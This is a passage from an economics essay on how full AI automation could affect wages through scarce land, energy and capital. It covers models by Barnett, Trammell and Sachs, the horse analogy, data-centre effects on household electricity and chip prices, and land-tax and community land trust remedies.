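At first the scarce inputs would be factories, roads and other equipment. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would require extensive planning and slow permitting. If output is *L*^0.65 × *K*^0.35, where *L* is the number of workers, human and artificial, and *K* is the amount of equipment, then a tenfold increase in *L* with no change in *K* lowers wages by 55%. Wages recover as the equipment catches up, and Barnett thinks AI might speed up innovation enough to keep them rising for many years.

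Land and energy matter more in the long run, because investment can't create more of them indefinitely. In Barnett's formula, output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *A* is technology, *L* is workers, *K* is equipment, *W* is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both workers and equipment raises output only about 500-fold, so wages halve. Doubling *A* would make up for this, but technology can't improve forever. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

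Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers would keep pushing pay down until wages covered only the cost of running an AI. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and stop the fall. But an AI might do the same work on less than the roughly 100 watts a human body uses, so wages could fall below human subsistence. In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

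These odds are only about wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, welfare or charity. People without wealth would have only welfare and charity.

The land calculation gives some reason to doubt the 20-year figure, at least if land is what runs short. Workers and equipment would have to grow a thousandfold to halve wages, and a modest improvement in technology would cancel the effect. But the formula assumes that land's share of income stays at 10% however scarce it gets. If other inputs can't easily replace land, its share will rise and wages will fall faster.

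Capital has raised wages throughout the industrial age because people still had to run the machines and new industries needed workers. Neither would be true under full automation, so past wage growth doesn't support the objection that AI, as a form of capital, would raise wages too.

An economy near the limits of physics would probably be very rich on average, but wages would still matter to a person with neither capital nor a right to support. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress suggested that someone with no money could borrow some, live on part of it and invest the rest. But borrowing without savings is usually difficult, and a lender could make the same investment directly and keep the whole return.

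Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues from comparative advantage that if chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. This is a good argument as long as the main shortage is of something only AI needs. It fails if the land or electricity AI needs also runs short, because people then have to bid against AI's owners for food and heating.

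### Priced out of machines

People can make more machines, but not more land. *Wages under superintelligence*, which Gwern.net's *'tech economics' directory* attributes to Brown (2025), argues that AI could still price people out of machines. It assumes that a superintelligence produces more than people do from each unit of capital, in every task.

Suppose a person with a workshop machine makes $100 worth of goods a day, and an AI that costs $10 a day to run makes $300 worth with the same machine. Competing AI companies would pay up to $290 a day for the machine. At $100 a day, the person would already earn nothing, so they would be outbid and have to work by hand, making perhaps only $5 a day.

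Brown argues that the result holds even if capital accumulates rapidly, so building more machines may not solve this. The interest rate could be one reason. If a machine costs $40 a day in wear and interest, competition between its makers should bring the rent down to $40, and the person could rent one and keep $60. But if investors can always earn more by investing in AI production, they will demand the same return on a machine that a person rents, so the rent will be far more than $40 a day.

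Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) work this out in a model in *Robots*. Some firms use machines and workers, while others use only robots. Each unit of investment in robots produces *Θ* units of goods. Investors buy machines for workers only if those machines earn at least as much as robots. When capital and labour are equally important in the firms that employ workers, the wage is 1/(4*Θ*). This is the tenant farmer's formula with robot productivity in place of rent. If robots become four times as productive, wages fall by three-quarters, even though nothing in the model is as scarce as land.

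Better robots also raise the return on savings, so people who save get some of the gains. If capital accounts for a third of ordinary firms' costs and people save 20% of their pay, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29%. Higher returns on savings reduce a saver's lifetime loss to 19%. Someone too poor to save would lose the full 29%. The only generation to gain is the one that earned its wages before the robots improved and invested its savings in them.

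Brown's assumption is much stronger than it looks, because an AI that does physical work needs a body, which is also capital. A repairer who earns $30 a day with $300 worth of tools produces 10 cents a day for each dollar of equipment. A $20,000 robot with the same tools would have to earn $2,030 a day to match that ratio. People could therefore keep jobs that need few tools for some time after robots became better at them, but this protection would gradually disappear as robots got cheaper.

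### When full automation raises wages

Almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. But Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that economic theory alone does not settle whether wages would rise or fall. The table gives his results for the simplest case, with one kind of worker and one kind of capital.

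| If labour and capital both double, output… | Workers still add something machines can't fully replace | A fixed amount of machinery can replace any worker |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles, for instance because land is scarce | Unclear | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| more than doubles, for instance because of specialisation | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell points out that if a robot could do a day's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the price of a kilowatt-hour would rise to a day's wage. People often overlook this when they ask why anyone would pay them if a robot could do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. The owner of the power station would get rich, and the worker could still earn the same wage. However, a worker who heated a home with electricity would also pay the higher price.

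In the middle row, robots affect wages much as population growth does, so wages depend on whether the supply of tools keeps pace. Wages rise if robots are expensive compared with the tools that both people and robots use, because more of the extra investment then goes into tools, and fall if robots are comparatively cheap.

The table does not cover Trammell's example, mentioned earlier, in which capital moves to production that employs nobody and wages fall towards zero. This happens if technology improves much faster in such production than in production that employs people. If both improve equally fast, wages rise, and at some gap in between, they stay flat. Krugman describes a mild form of the same shift, in which data centres crowd out factories.

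Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell replied that he took no position on how likely those conditions were, but might be more pessimistic than Barnett because capital could move away from uses that help workers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex to automate. They also calculate that wages would stagnate at a low level if machines could fully replace workers. Trammell considers this calculation misguided because it depends on an arbitrary choice of what to hold constant as machines become better substitutes for workers. Economists therefore can't work out future wages from today's data without guessing how production would change.

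### What horses lacked

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. When their numbers peaked, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland grew their feed. Tractors did the work for less, and farmers used that land for other crops.

Machines eventually reduced the demand for horses, but the number of horses grew for decades after railways arrived, because goods still had to be hauled to and from the stations. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the same pattern for people. Computers raise wages while they do only a few jobs, but wages can fall once computers do most of them. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence about wages under full automation.

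In *What About The Horses?* (2025), an essay in the LessWrong forum's collection *Economic Consequences of AGI*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will fare better against AI than horses did against engines. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI may be a thousand times better than people at programming and only twice as good at economics. People can specialise where AI's advantage is smallest, learn new jobs and use new tools. Tabarrok's worst case is that fairly expensive robots with human-level intelligence replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

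Readers objected that horses had advantages too, since they could find their own food, heal and reproduce. Horses still lost most of their jobs, because manufacturers could always build more engines.

A clearer difference between people and horses is that people can own property. If horses had owned the land that grew their oats, they could have lived on the rent after tractors arrived. People who own land or shares could live on the income from them, but people without wealth are in much the same position as the horses in this respect.

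Some doubt that property would protect even its owners. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that the feudal aristocracy lost its relative power during the Industrial Revolution despite its wealth and control of the political system. However, aristocrats who lost their position to factory owners rarely went hungry, so their decline isn't evidence that land fails to keep its owners out of deprivation.

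In a democracy, people without wealth can also vote for a share of what machines produce. They may be a majority, so this could be their strongest protection. People in dictatorships have less protection. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* warns that democracies redistribute partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. If machines can keep the economy strong without healthy and educated workers, governments will have one less reason to help people without wealth.

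Unlike horses, people can also trade with one another, but they need land and energy to make most of what they would sell. Personal services need the least. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a very mild preference for human work could keep labour's share of income high, because machines can multiply while the population limits the number of human workers. Something similar happened to horses, which now number more than 6 million in the United States, about twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and showing them.

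### Data centres and household bills

AI already competes with households for electricity. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 projects announced in Texas, with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, they estimate that this demand would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household electricity prices. For a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is almost $200 a year, or about 1% of average pre-tax income in the poorest fifth of American households. Roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for transmission lines.

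Demand from data centres has also raised costs on the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Suppliers there buy electricity and also pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's availability payments. That is about $140 a person, though businesses bear part of it.

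Across the country, however, electricity prices have tended to rise less where data centres have grown more. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds this pattern in state data but notes that states with lower prices have attracted more data centres. Cheap electricity may therefore have drawn in data centres, rather than data centres holding down prices. Wiser and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, also found that growth in total electricity demand was associated with lower prices between 2019 and 2024.

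Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a grid has large fixed costs. If its lines cost $100 million a year and carry a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents to cover them. A data centre that uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours lowers this to 8 cents if the existing lines can carry the extra load. If it requires new lines that cost $50 million a year, everyone pays 12 cents. The studies of past prices cover years when many grids had spare capacity, so they are a poor guide to prices once that capacity runs out.

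AI has affected the price of memory chips more clearly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised the prices of some memory chips by up to 60% since September, as companies rushed to build data centres. In December 2025 the research firm Counterpoint estimated that phones with a wholesale price under $200 cost 20% to 30% more to make than at the start of the year, compared with 10% to 15% more for more expensive phones. A cheap phone may be the only device on which a poor person can use AI, so higher memory prices make AI less affordable for the people with the least access to it.

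The effect on land prices is still local. Data centre companies pay far more than farmers for sites near power lines and fibre-optic cables, but they don't need much land. Even at 1,000 acres a gigawatt, the Texas projects would take up about 39,000 acres, or 0.03% of the state's farmland. Solar farms that generated all the projects' electricity would need roughly a million acres, still less than 1%. But if that demand for land doubled about seven more times, it would take up all of the state's farmland.

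### More energy and more usable land

High prices encourage people to produce more, and AI can help them do it. In the Texas model, allowing new gas power stations near the data centres cuts the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. AI could design better solar panels, run power stations more efficiently and find new deposits of metal. The planet is not about to run out of energy, because the sunlight reaching its surface carries several thousand times as much energy as humanity uses.

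The supply of useful land can grow too. Farmers now get about three times as much grain from an acre as they did in the early 1960s. If AI raised yields again, people could grow their food on less land. Data centres and solar panels can also go in deserts where nobody farms. Trammell notes that only a small share of output currently goes to pay for natural resources, which suggests that they do not yet limit the economy much.

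Extra supply may take a long time to arrive, however. A company can fill a data centre with chips in months, while a power station and its transmission lines may take years to build. Cheaper power in 2035 would do little for a household that can't pay its electricity bill today. Some land also has no substitute. For example, AI can't create another street within walking distance of a hospital, though cheap self-driving transport might make that street less valuable by shortening journeys from distant homes.

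Energy prices also depend on how fast demand grows relative to supply. If supply doubles every ten years and automated producers' demand doubles every two, prices will rise. Under full automation, robots could build power stations too, so supply might keep up until land, materials or pollution limits held it back.

### Sharing the rent

If automation raises land rents, a government could tax them and share out the money. Suppose the country in the land example has one acre per person, but a fifth of the people own all of it, five acres each. The tax would fund an equal dividend for everyone, including the four-fifths who own no land.

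| | Income of a person without land | Income of an owner of five acres |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of 0.5, no tax | 0.5 | 3 |
| Rent of 2, no tax | 0.125 | 10.125 |
| Rent of 2, tax of 18.75% | 0.5 | 8.625 |
| Rent of 2, tax of 100% | 2.125 | 2.125 |

A tax of less than a fifth would fully compensate people without land and still leave landowners with almost three times their original income. A higher tax would make everyone without land better off than before automation.

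Economists have favoured land taxes at least since Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879), because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Landlords can't easily pass the tax on to tenants, since they already charge as much as tenants will pay. But officials have to value the land separately from the buildings on it, or the tax will discourage building. The tax also lowers the price of land, which hurts a family that has just borrowed to buy a home. A pensioner with a valuable house and a small income may not have the cash to pay it.

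Machines are harder to tax because owners can build fewer of them or move them abroad. In a model by Sachs and colleagues, though, a tax on retired people's income from capital could leave every generation better off. The government gives each young worker the amount by which robots have lowered their wage, and savers still earn a higher return after tax than before. The result depends on people saving the same share of their income whatever the tax, and they may not do this in practice.

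A government dividend fixed at $1,000 a year buys less if rents and energy prices soar, but a dividend set as a fixed share of all land and resource income rises with those prices, so it insures poor people against being outbid.

Shared ownership can protect people more directly. A community land trust owns land for the long term and lets people on low incomes live on it for less than the market price. A trust that refused to sell to a data centre company would keep its residents' homes affordable, but it wouldn't help people on the waiting list. Singapore does something similar on a much larger scale. The state owns most of the land, and more than three-quarters of residents live in flats built by a public agency. Most of these residents buy their flats on long leases.

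Where electricity is the problem, regulators can change who pays for the grid. In the Texas model, household costs rise by 1.87 cents per kilowatt-hour if data centres pay no share of transmission costs. A regulator could also guarantee each household a basic amount of electricity at a low price and charge large users for the new lines they need.

All these measures work best in the countries where the rents arise. A Kenyan family might pay more for imported fuel, phones and fertiliser because of a data centre boom in Texas, but would get no share of the Texan rents.
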